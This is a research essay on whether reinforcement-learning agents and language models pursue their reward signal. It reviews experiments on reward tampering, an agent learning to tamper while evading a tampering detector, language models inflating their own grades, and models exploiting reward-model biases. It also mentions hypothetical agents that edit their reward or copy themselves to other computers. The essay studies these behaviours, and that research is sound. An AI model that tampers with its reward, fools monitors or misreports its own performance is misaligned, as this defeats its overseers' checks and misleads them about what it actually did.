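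If the agent's predictor came to stand for the user's fitness, the agent would not be drawn to the paint shaker, however much reward the reward function would give for using it. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to ensure this. The agent will use its value function to evaluate plans unlike any it has tried, and updating the value function afterwards won't help if the plan was to edit the reward function or copy itself to other computers. He accepts that flaws in the reward function and the value function might cancel out, but sees no reason to expect it.

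In the comments, one reader argued that developers would have to solve this problem anyway, because agents that game their rewards would produce research papers and code that only look good, and so would stop improving. Byrnes replied that developers could withhold the reward until the result was confirmed, for example until the money was in the bank. This would require agents that can learn from rare rewards, which he expects someone to build. The delay would make the agent useful without changing its goals, so in his view commercial success would be poor evidence that those goals were good.

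### What would settle it for a given agent

The predictor is limited first by what it can observe. If the counter is out of sight and its reading isn't in the input, the predictor has to rely on other features that correlate with reward, such as how the box looks. These may not be the features the developers care about. For example, if an inspector checks only the top of each box and sets the counter accordingly, "painted on top" predicts the rewards better than "painted all over". An RL² agent, by contrast, receives its past rewards as input, so it has access to the recorded number from the start.

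Experience of tampering can settle whether the predictor tracks the box or the counter. Suppose the robot once knocks the counter, which then shows 1 while the box is still bare. The weighted-sum predictor can fit this episode along with the others only if w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1, so with enough training a single accident turns it into a predictor of the counter. Developers can use the same effect to make it track the box instead. If they set the counter to 1 by hand in one episode, leave the box bare and record a reward of 0, the only exact fit is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. But that reward had to be written somewhere, perhaps in a file that overrides the counter, and a predictor that tracked the file would fit every episode, including the corrected one.

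An agent that knows how its training works might think of editing the file without ever having seen anyone do it, and might correctly predict the result. Whether it then made the edit would depend on how it chose plans. If it chose them by the number it expected the training program to record, this knowledge would be enough to make the edit attractive. An agent that chose plans with a value function trained only on painted boxes could predict the same number and still continue painting boxes.

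## Have such agents gone after the reward signal in experiments?

Researchers have often seen small agents tamper with their reward. But tampering can happen in two ways, and only one of them is good evidence about the agent's goal.

In *learned tampering*, the painting robot might knock the counter by accident, and the reward would reinforce this until the robot went straight to the counter. This is ordinary reinforcement, since the robot would have learned to ring a bell in the same way if ringing it had raised the reward. In *inferred tampering*, a robot that had never gained anything by touching the counter would set it by hand the first time it could, because it had worked out that this would raise the reward. That would be evidence that reward was already its goal.

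A robot could set the counter by accident, so a single instance wouldn't show that it was going after reward. If robots knock a lamp beside the counter in 5 per cent of episodes, they would have to set the counter much more often than that to rule out accidents. To meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, they would also have to set the counter instead of painting.

### Buckets and whisky in gridworlds

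In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, in grid worlds of at most ten by ten cells. A2C is an actor-critic agent that learns by policy gradients, and Rainbow extends Q-learning. In one world, the agent waters tomatoes by walking onto them, and each tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered to the agent. When the agent steps into a cell that holds a bucket, every tomato looks watered to it while the real plants dry out.

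Both agents learned to tamper by using the bucket. They earned a high reward but scored badly on a hidden measure of how many tomatoes were actually watered. The bucket was there throughout the million training steps, and Rainbow began by moving entirely at random, so it had many chances to walk in by accident. Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of each agent's 20 runs, so the results don't show how often such agents would learn to tamper.

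In two of their other worlds, the agent's behavior depended on its update rule. In the first, a flask of whisky gives a reward of 5 but makes nine in ten of the agent's later moves random, which delays a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin. Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, learned to drink the whisky. Q-learning values the situation after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the coin, so it predicts too high a return. When the researchers replaced Q-learning with Sarsa, an update that uses the actions the agent actually takes next, Rainbow avoided the whisky.

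In the second, the agent has to pass a cell where it has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted, which leaves it stuck until the episode ends. It can prevent this by first taking a detour to press a button that disables the interruption, and doing so raises the average return. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow learned no preference either way. The interruption replaced Rainbow's move to the left with a move up, and the training code credited the result to the move up, so Rainbow's estimate of the return from moving left never fell. In both cases, an agent that chose its actions by predicted return missed reward it could have had, though neither case is reward tampering.

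### A reward stored in blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a three-dimensional world in which an agent controls an avatar that collects apples. The agent's reward is the distance along one axis between two blocks, which the avatar can move. At every step, the program places the first block so that this distance equals the correct reward. If the avatar moves that block, the next reward is wrong. The program works from the second block's original position, so if the avatar carries that block 20 units in the direction that increases the reward, every later reward is 20 too high. The agent also receives the reward as part of its observation.

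Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained several agents in this world in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

Their standard agent was based on R2D2, the model-free agent that Schrittwieser and colleagues compared with MuZero. It tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. The same kind of agent earned 14.8 when trained on a reward it could not touch. That agent still disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so, which gives an idea of how often accidents happen. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the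 blocks in order, and recommend comparing agents with a baseline.

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. This looked purposeful, but it was also learned tampering, because the blocks had been within reach throughout the agent's training. That training lasted roughly 300 million steps, three times as long as the other agents' training.

Uesato and colleagues also added a tampering detector. They trained a network to recognise tampering, subtracted a penalty when it detected any, and ended the episode if it gave a probability of tampering above 50 per cent. The detector ended 98 per cent of episodes when they tried it on a standard agent trained without it. An agent trained with it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46 per cent of episodes. Reinforcement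 can produce this behaviour by strengthening whichever ways of moving the blocks go unpunished, even though a person who did the same would be hiding something.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues tested a remedy that starts by replacing reward with *approval*, a score for how good an action is in the long run. The agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, so the discount factor can be 0. In the experiments, the score came from a value network that had learned the task with a secure reward.

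Approval alone doesn't remove the gain from tampering. Suppose working has an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the reading. An agent that gets feedback on the action it takes receives a reading of 1 for working and 10 for tampering.

*Decoupled approval* draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. If the policy works half the time and tampers half the time, and tampering adds 10 points, feedback on working is 1 or 11, for an average of 6. Feedback on tampering is 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Working still scores 1 point higher, as it would without tampering, so the policy shifts towards working. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy-gradient update is the same as it would be without tampering, as long as tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asked about. Many realistic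 kinds of tampering would break that condition.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on observed reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning on a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

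The agents trained with ordinary approval tampered when they came close to a block while collecting apples, but they didn't go out of their way to reach one. This fits Cohen's suggestion that an agent with a short horizon has less reason to tamper.

Q-learning tampered more than the policy-gradient method under both kinds of approval, but this is only weak evidence that acting directly on a prediction makes tampering more likely. Each agent was run only twice, and Q-learning needed an extra correction for decoupling to work. Without the correction, its tampering rate was 19 per cent. Both methods ignored future feedback, and the team didn't train a policy-gradient agent on ordinary reward, where the comparison would have been more informative.

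Another agent in the same world used the blocks to read an expert's recommended action and learned to copy it. It could have made the expert easier to copy by fixing the blocks in place, but it did not. Its training rewarded matching the expert's action, so a larger number would not have helped it.

### A button that stopped agents from learning

A more recent experiment shows that counting how often an agent tampers can be misleading. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained PPO agents in a gridworld where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three artificial needs, each of which started at 0.5 and grew over time. The *drive* is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward for relieving needs at each step was the amount by which the drive fell. One of the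 seven actions was a tamper button that set all three needs to 0.

The extra rewards from pressing the button can never total more than 0.75 in an episode, however often the agent presses. The agent loses reward when its needs grow back and the drive rises, so these rewards add up to the drive at the start of the episode minus the drive at the end. Reaching the goal quickly adds almost 1. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of this world and found that each had a route to the goal that earned more than 0.75. The best policy was to press once or twice and still reach the goal.

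The agents did not go after the reward signal. With the button, they learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second gridworld, they learned it in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. Their policies stayed close to uniform, meaning they chose actions almost at random. An agent acting this way would press the button about 91 times in an episode of 640 steps. Metoyer classifies agents as tampering repeatedly if they press it more than five times, so an agent that had learned nothing would be included.

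These agents had the button from the start, and they ended up with less reward than they could have had. The result shows that a tampering option can spoil learning, and it would be a mistake to read it as pursuit of reward. A charge of 0.1 per press was enough to restore the task in every run. (Metoyer sees a parallel in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), where reinforcement learning fixed language models in locally rewarding habits before they found safer ones.)

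### Judging an update by present values

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used the agent's current values to decide which experiences to discard from training, so that the agent couldn't learn to tamper from them. Their method puts into practice the principle of scoring the future with the current reward function, which Everitt and colleagues had analysed in theory.

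The method adds a check to an ordinary learner. When a recorded reward differs from the output of the agent's reward predictor, the program trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then simulates both policies and scores them with the agent's current reward predictor and value function. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience.

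Suppose the painting robot's predictor tracks painted boxes, and the robot sets the counter to 10 by accident. The copy that learns from this experience will set the counter and score 0, while the copy that doesn't will paint and score 0.81, so the program discards the experience. But if the predictor had split the credit between the box and the counter, it would give a score of 5 for setting the counter to 10, so the program would keep the experience and the robot would learn to tamper.

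Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. Without the check, DDQN (a form of Q-learning) and TD3 (an actor-critic method for continuous movement) learned to exploit the flaws in their rewards. With the check, they did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

One of the robot tasks clearly shows how learned tampering begins. An arm earns reward for reaching a target whose position changes each episode. A hidden button also pays 50 if the tip of the arm stays in one small region for 15 steps in a row, which almost never happens through random movement. TD3 typically found the button only when the target happened to lie in that region, so that doing the task also held the button down. After that, it learned to press the button for the extra reward.

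The check worked only because the agents' values had formed before they encountered the flaw. All the agents first trained on data without tampering, and in one gridworld 300 steps were enough. Without this training, the method did no better than the ordinary learner. In the tomato world, the method also needed a simulator that showed the real tomatoes rather than the view from inside the bucket.

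Much of the protection may come from that early training alone. When the researchers dropped the check and froze the reward predictor after the early training, the agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. This fits Byrnes's "finders keepers" account, in which the first thing to predict reward correctly keeps the credit. But in one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy learned to exploit errors in the frozen predictor. Its predicted return rose far above what it could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed.

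Turner describes a similar protection, in which an agent foresees that pressing the reward button would change its goals and so leaves it alone. In this experiment, the programmers supplied the foresight. The agent can still press the button while exploring, and the check only stops it from learning to press it again. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's present values can be used to block learned tampering, but not that ordinary training makes an agent want to protect those values.

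The timing of the check also matters. Comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent tampering, because behaviour changes only after the critic has begun to value tampering. By then, the agent's current values already favour it.

### Would a strongly exploring agent press a distant button?

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, one reader proposed a bet about which agents would learn to control their own reward. In the proposed experiment, an agent does a simple task near its starting point in a gridworld. Later, in another part of the grid, an automatic system sets a pattern of buttons, and the final pattern determines the reward. In 99 per cent of episodes the pattern matches how well the agent did the task, and in 1 per cent it is random.

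The commenter's predictions depended on the design:

- An ordinary agent trained by gradient descent would learn the task and never learn to use the buttons, provided that random presses usually brought a very bad reward. If they were fairly harmless, a sizeable fraction of agents would learn to use them.
- A sizeable fraction of model-based agents such as EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, would learn to use the buttons even if mistakes were costly.
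- Agent57, a DeepMind program for Atari games that gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, would be much better at exploring the buttons and would learn to collect the last 1 per cent.

An agent can gain little from that last 1 per cent. If success gives a reward of 1 and a random pattern gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, an agent that always does the task averages 0.995. Full control of the buttons would add 0.005 per episode, so an agent would need a strong drive to explore, or a good model, to pursue that gain.

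Turner replied that he would make somewhat similar predictions, but that his claim was about agents that don't come across the button early in training. He argued that by the time such an agent is smart enough to understand a distant button, it won't want to press it. The commenter answered that Agent57 or a successor would press the button as soon as it worked out how. They said the features that let an agent succeed at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, are much the same as those that make an agent act as if reward motivated it. Turner had not looked into Agent57, but he expected it not to behave that way in the cases he had in mind.

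The robot arm experiment gives the commenter some support. The arm must already be fairly good at the task to hold its tip on a target for 15 steps, so TD3 probably found the button after it had learned something about reaching. The discovery still changed its behaviour, which shows that finding the button late is no protection by itself. The case doesn't refute Turner's claim about smarter agents, because TD3 lacked the foresight to avoid the button. A bonus for unfamiliar situations would also push an agent towards a button it might otherwise have avoided.

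That push could come from curiosity rather than the task's reward. Metoyer recounts an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave a curiosity-driven agent a television and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning, although it had nothing to do with the task. If Agent57 pressed the distant button, its first press might likewise come from curiosity, and its later presses might be learned tampering. The bet would settle who predicts behaviour better, but it wouldn't show that the agent wanted reward before it pressed.

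### The missing test of planners

No published experiment seems to give a MuZero-type or Dreamer-type agent a way to tamper with its reward, or to compare such an agent with a policy-gradient agent in the same environment. The closest is a demonstration in *AIXIjs*, a gridworld with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with a number of about 10¹⁶, but that agent is built to maximise reward.

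Inferred tampering is most plausible in planners, because they can evaluate actions they have never tried. A Dreamer agent could even practise tampering in imagination and then tamper the first time it got a real chance.

Researchers could keep the counter behind glass while the painting robot learned to paint, so that it saw the counter change but never touched it. In other rooms, the robot could handle loose counters and learn how to set them. The researchers would train only the dynamics model and the policy prior on those rooms, because recording rewards of 0 there would teach the reward predictor to ignore counters and spoil the test. They would then freeze all the weights and remove the glass. If the robot set the counter straight away and left the box bare, far more often than it touched other objects within reach, it would be going after a reading that had never brought it any reward.

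## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning predict or pursue their reward?

A planner such as MuZero has to learn about reward from the rewards it receives. A language model is first pretrained to predict text, including textbooks on reinforcement learning, mark schemes and stories about students who cheat, so it can have a concept of reward before it receives any. But the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models don't show the model its reward or require it to predict reward, as MuZero's training does.

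### Critics and group averages

In reinforcement learning on text, the language model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually arrives once, after the last token. It comes from either a reward model or a *verifier*, such as a program that checks whether the final numerical answer is right.

PPO trains a critic to predict this reward from each point in the text. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, use a version without discounting, in which the advantage of a token reduces to

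final reward − V(text before the token)

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem when it starts writing and an 80 per cent chance once it has found the key step. If the critic is accurate and the answer earns a reward of 1, the first token has an advantage of 0.7 and a token just after the key step has 0.2. If the answer earns 0, the advantages are −0.3 and −0.8, so the update mostly discourages what the model wrote after the key step.

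This critic is a second network as large as the policy (*Unlocking the Critic*, 2026). Developers often start it from a copy of the reward model (*GRPO-λ*, 2025), which doesn't predict the policy's expected return. Training may not make the critic very precise. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics can tell responses apart but fail to track how the value changes within a response, so such a critic might give nearly the same estimate before and after the key step.

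Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program calculates an advantage for each one:

(reward of the answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. In the usual version of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not that token helped. If all four answers earn the same reward, the standard deviation is 0. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that programs then either skip the group or add a small constant to the divisor. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO differs from PPO only in how it calculates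 the advantage.

The group average estimates the same quantity as a critic would at the start of an answer, but no network learns it. The program computes the average from a handful of rewards and then discards it. A model trained this way is therefore close to a REINFORCE agent.

Published reports suggest that methods without a critic now dominate. *Unlocking the Critic*, from September 2026, says that developers train recent reasoning and agentic systems without a value network, citing reports on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi and MiniMax models. Other researchers still develop versions of PPO with critics, and companies that don't publish their methods may use either.

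In an experiment described in *Unlocking the Critic*, researchers took an actor and a critic from a PPO run on mathematics problems, froze the critic, and continued to train the actor with the critic's estimates as the only reward. The actor at first outperformed one trained with ordinary PPO on real rewards, but then lost the gain. It may have learned to exploit errors in the critic, as the simulated four-legged robot did with its frozen reward predictor.

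### Output probabilities as a value function

Even without a critic, one can read a language model's outputs as predicted returns. Before each token, the model gives every candidate a score called a *logit*, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that this conversion has the same form as the best policy in a type of reinforcement learning that also values variety in the agent's choices:

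π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β]

V(s) = β log Σ exp[Q(s, a) / β]

Here β sets how strongly the policy favours actions with a higher Q. The logits serve as the Q values, so if two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 and β is 1, then V is 2.31 and the tokens' probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each reward function for text generation corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function of this kind, and vice versa. Every language model is therefore optimal for some reward function. This is true even of a model with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a model represents the reward its developers used. Unlike a Q-learning robot's estimates, the logits can't be wrong about the return from an action, because the reward function is derived from them.

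The reading becomes more informative after *direct preference optimization* (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, without a separate reward model. It gives each token an implied score that depends on how far its probability has moved from that of a reference model:

β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)]

If training doubles the probability of a token and β is 0.1, the token scores 0.07. Training pushes the preferred answer's total score above the other answer's, so the model's probabilities come to encode a reward function that fits people's preferences.

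Rafailov and colleagues found that the scores of individual tokens partly indicate which parts of an answer deserve credit. They also proved that searching for probable text in a DPO model is equivalent to searching for text with a high reward, and a simple search improved the model's answers. But the model doesn't normally do this search. It also has no separate estimate of return to use in choosing, since the logits determine its choice directly.

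### Teaching a model to predict its own score

Some newer methods train the policy itself to predict its reward. *FABSVer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model learns to solve problems and judge its own solutions, and a program checks both the solutions and the judgments.

Liu and colleagues built a method of this kind called RISE. A verifier gives a solution 1 if the final answer is correct and in a box, −0.5 if it is in a box but wrong, and −1 if there is no box. The program then shows the model the problem, its own solution and these rules, and the model writes a critique and predicts the score. It gets a reward if its prediction matches the verifier's score exactly, so it gains nothing by rating a wrong answer highly. PPO updates the model on the solutions and critiques together.

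LaSeR, a method from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, gets the prediction from a single probability. When the model has finished an answer, the program looks up the probability that the next token would be z, a token that otherwise never appears. It calculates

r_s = β_v × [log π(z | problem, answer) − c]

where c is the average log-probability of z before training, about −23 for one of the models, and β_v is 0.1. The loss for an answer is the squared difference between r_s and the verifier's reward r_v, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

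L = (r_s − r_v)²

If the log-probability of z is −15, then r_s is 0.1 × (−15 + 23) = 0.8, and the loss is 0.04 if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong. To predict a reward of exactly 1, the model has to raise the log-probability to −13, which is a probability of about two in a million. The token is still so unlikely that the prediction barely affects what the model writes.

The formula comes from the best solution to the problem of judging answers under a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In that solution, the reward equals the scaled change in log-probability plus a correction term, which is almost zero because z was initially so improbable. Yang and colleagues add the loss, multiplied by 0.1, to ordinary GRPO training. Later in training, the self-predicted score also makes up a tenth of the advantage.

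Both teams tested their models on five sets of mathematics problems, but Yang and colleagues tested OctoThinker on only three of theirs. The first figure in each cell is the result of the same training without self-scoring.

| Model | Method | Judging its own answers | Solving problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RISE | 26.8 → 74.5 | 24.0 → 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RISE | 35.8 → 74.3 | 32.5 → 33.5 |
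| Qwen2.5-7B | RISE | 46.6 → 69.2 | 41.7 → 42.9 |
| OctoThinker-3B | LaSeR | 51.0 → 72.5 | 30.8 → 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LaSeR | 49.2 → 79.6 | 41.8 → 42.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | LaSeR | 38.8 → 77.6 | 45.0 → 45.5 |

RISE measures judging by the percentage of scores a model predicts exactly, which can make a weak model look better at judging than it is. The smallest model solved 24.4 per cent of its problems, so if all its answers were in boxes, it could have reached 75.6 per cent by always predicting −0.5. It did learn something about judging, because on the easiest set it solved 54.6 per cent of the problems and judged 75.9 per cent of its answers correctly. LaSeR reports F1 scores, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct answers and accuracy on wrong ones, so a model that always gave the same verdict would get 0. By this measure, the Qwen model trained with LaSeR judged its own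 answers about as well as a separate reward model ten times its size, which scored 80.0.

Learning to predict the score can also affect how the model solves problems. Models trained with RISE wrote phrases such as "let's verify" more often, and when the 7B model did so, its accuracy was 6.5 points higher than that of the version without self-scoring. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge answers also made it better at producing them. In LaSeR, however, the prediction alone had little effect on the Qwen model, which solved 41.1 per cent of problems when its own scores were not used to compute the advantage.

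These methods train the same network to act and to predict reward, as UNREAL did for a game-playing agent. The model makes its prediction after finishing an answer, so the prediction can't guide that answer. It learns to predict the verifier's verdict, including any errors, though in mathematics the verdict nearly always matches correctness. Yang and colleagues found that self-scoring was much less accurate on broader reasoning questions, where the verifier was a small language model.

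### Value signals inside models

A model may also predict success without any special training. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such predictions in the hidden layers of language models. They defined the value of a piece of text as the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from there. They then used temporal-difference learning to train a probe, a small separate network, to estimate this value from the numbers in one layer. The probe remained about as accurate when they kept less than 1 per cent of these numbers as inputs, and they call the ones they kept *value neurons*.

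The signal is modest before the model starts to answer. Given one problem the model would solve and one it wouldn't, the probe assigned a higher value to the one it would solve 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and question length alone was right 62 per cent of the time. By the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80 per cent.

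Xu and colleagues also found what they call *dopamine neurons*, which track temporal-difference errors. They measured these errors by having the model complete its answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If 20 per cent of attempts starting just before a paragraph succeeded, and 70 per cent of those starting just after it did, the paragraph's error was +0.5. In their examples, one neuron's activation rose sharply when the model found a key step and fell when it made a mistake.

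To test whether the value neurons affect the model's performance, the researchers set the most important 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer at a time of a 7B model. Averaged over four layers, this cut its score on a mathematics test from 75.2 per cent to 20.3 per cent. Zeroing random neurons left the score at 74.6 per cent, and zeroing neurons chosen by a standard measure of importance left it at 65.8 per cent. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons cut scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 points but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

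Altering these neurons changed what the model could do, so the finding is more than a correlation. But it doesn't show that the model chooses its words by predicted reward, because a model's reasoning can fail for many other reasons. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that some value neurons may just be ones with unusually large activations. A better test would raise the signal whenever the model considered one of two methods, then check whether it used that method more often. The dopamine neurons came closer to guiding a choice, although an outside program made that choice. The program had models write four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one with the highest reading from these neurons. This solved 72.3 per cent of problems, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program chose at random.

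This study rewards correct answers, so the value neurons could represent whether an answer is correct rather than whether the verifier accepts it. Researchers could separate the two by training a model with an answer key that contains a consistent mistake, then checking whether the neurons predict correctness or agreement with the key.

The signal may also predate reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared two models that different teams had trained from the same base model and found that their value neurons overlapped far more than expected by chance. Both models could have inherited these neurons from pretraining.

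### Models whose own score is the reward

In RISE, an outside verifier corrects the model's predictions. Africa and Ting (2025) removed that correction in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They used REINFORCE to train Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds to do arithmetic, judge the sentiment of film reviews, and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

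When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model that received outside rewards and gave no grades reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so some of the inflation was unrelated to reward. The accuracy measure counts words shared with a reference summary, so a fairly good summary can score low, and a model that graded it 0.6 would appear to inflate its grade.

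The remaining inflation is learned tampering. Suppose the average reward so far is 0.7 and the model gives itself 0.9. The update then makes both the grade and the summary before it more likely, however poor the summary is. High grades become more common without the model representing them as its reward. The model also didn't have to choose between the grade and the task, because it could have written a good summary and still given itself full marks. Mistral did something like this in arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got 75 per cent of the answers right.

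Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, found a similar drift in a more realistic setting. A program turned each instruction into a checklist, the model checked its own answers against it, and the reward was the share of items the model marked as satisfied. After 400 steps, the measured reward had risen, but the model's score on an independent test of following instructions had fallen from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent. The researchers call this *always-yes collapse*, because the model ends up approving almost everything. They suggest that it begins partly because the model is most likely to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it writes most easily. To stabilise training, they added examples with known verdicts and a penalty for approving items that should fail.

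Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it. The model would need to understand what the grades are for, which it could learn from text.

### What the model has already read

In 2025 Turner wrote that when he compared reward to blue walls, he had not understood that pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible early in reinforcement learning. He added that training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts. He still thinks it is an empirical question whether this makes reward the model's goal.

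GRPO could strengthen such thoughts in the way he describes. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, and in four of them it first reasons about what the grader will check. If three of those four and one of the other four earn a reward of 1, each rewarded answer has an advantage of 1 and each unrewarded answer has −1. The advantages of the answers that mention the grader add up to +2, so the model will reason about the grader more often. If two answers of each kind earn the reward, the total is 0 and training doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken the habit.

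Reinforcement learning therefore makes thoughts about the grader more common where they help to earn reward. They might help a model that is doing the task honestly, for instance by reminding it to put its answer in a box. They help most when the grader has a flaw the model can exploit.

Turner had also considered that training on many tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward. A thought about reward could help with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, while a maze-solving routine is useless for sonnets. He added that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do whatever earns the reward. A thought that helps across tasks is easier to imagine in a language model, because one sentence about pleasing the grader fits any prompt.

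Pretraining also lets a language model respond to a grader it has only read about. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model asked for an odd number gave an even one. To respond this way, a MuZero agent would need to have received the grader's rewards, or to find them by searching with a learned model that already predicted them.

Marks and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model taught about a reward model's biases, and trained to exploit some of them, also exploited others. Simple reinforcement of particular habits can't easily explain this, since the model had never been rewarded for exploiting those other biases. However, the researchers gave the model the knowledge and trained it to use some of it, so the result is weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

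METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a security test seemed driven mainly by an interest in how the test's scorer worked. The design of the agents' training is not public.

### Architecture or prior knowledge?

Prior knowledge seems to do more than architecture to make reward a possible goal for language models. When developers use a critic, it is in a separate network from the policy, and GRPO has no critic. Self-scoring puts a reward prediction inside the policy, but so far it has mainly made models better at judging their own answers. A model can give a response like the even number without a critic or self-scoring, because it only needs to understand a description of the grader and act on it.

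A language model needs more than a concept of reward to pursue reward. Kwon and colleagues found that reward labels placed in a prompt had little influence on what language models did next, although the models could presumably read them. Training has to make the concept affect which words the model chooses, and it does so most strongly when pleasing the grader earns more reward than doing the task.

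Architecture could matter more if developers used a model's predictions of its own scores to choose a system's output. Liu and colleagues already do a simple version of this. Their 7B model writes eight answers to a problem and takes a vote weighted by the score it predicts for each. This raised accuracy to 49.8 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent for a model trained without self-scoring. The system as a whole then acts on predicted reward, much as a planner does. If the model had learned to predict a grader's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts, the vote would favour answers that exploit those mistakes, even if the model was not aiming to exploit them when it wrote the answers.

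Researchers could compare the two influences by training four copies of a small language model from scratch. Two would train on ordinary text, and two on text that doesn't discuss graders or reinforcement learning. One copy from each pair would then train with GRPO alone, and the other with GRPO plus LaSeR's additional loss. The same flawed grader would score all four copies, and the researchers would count how often each one abandoned the task for a higher score.
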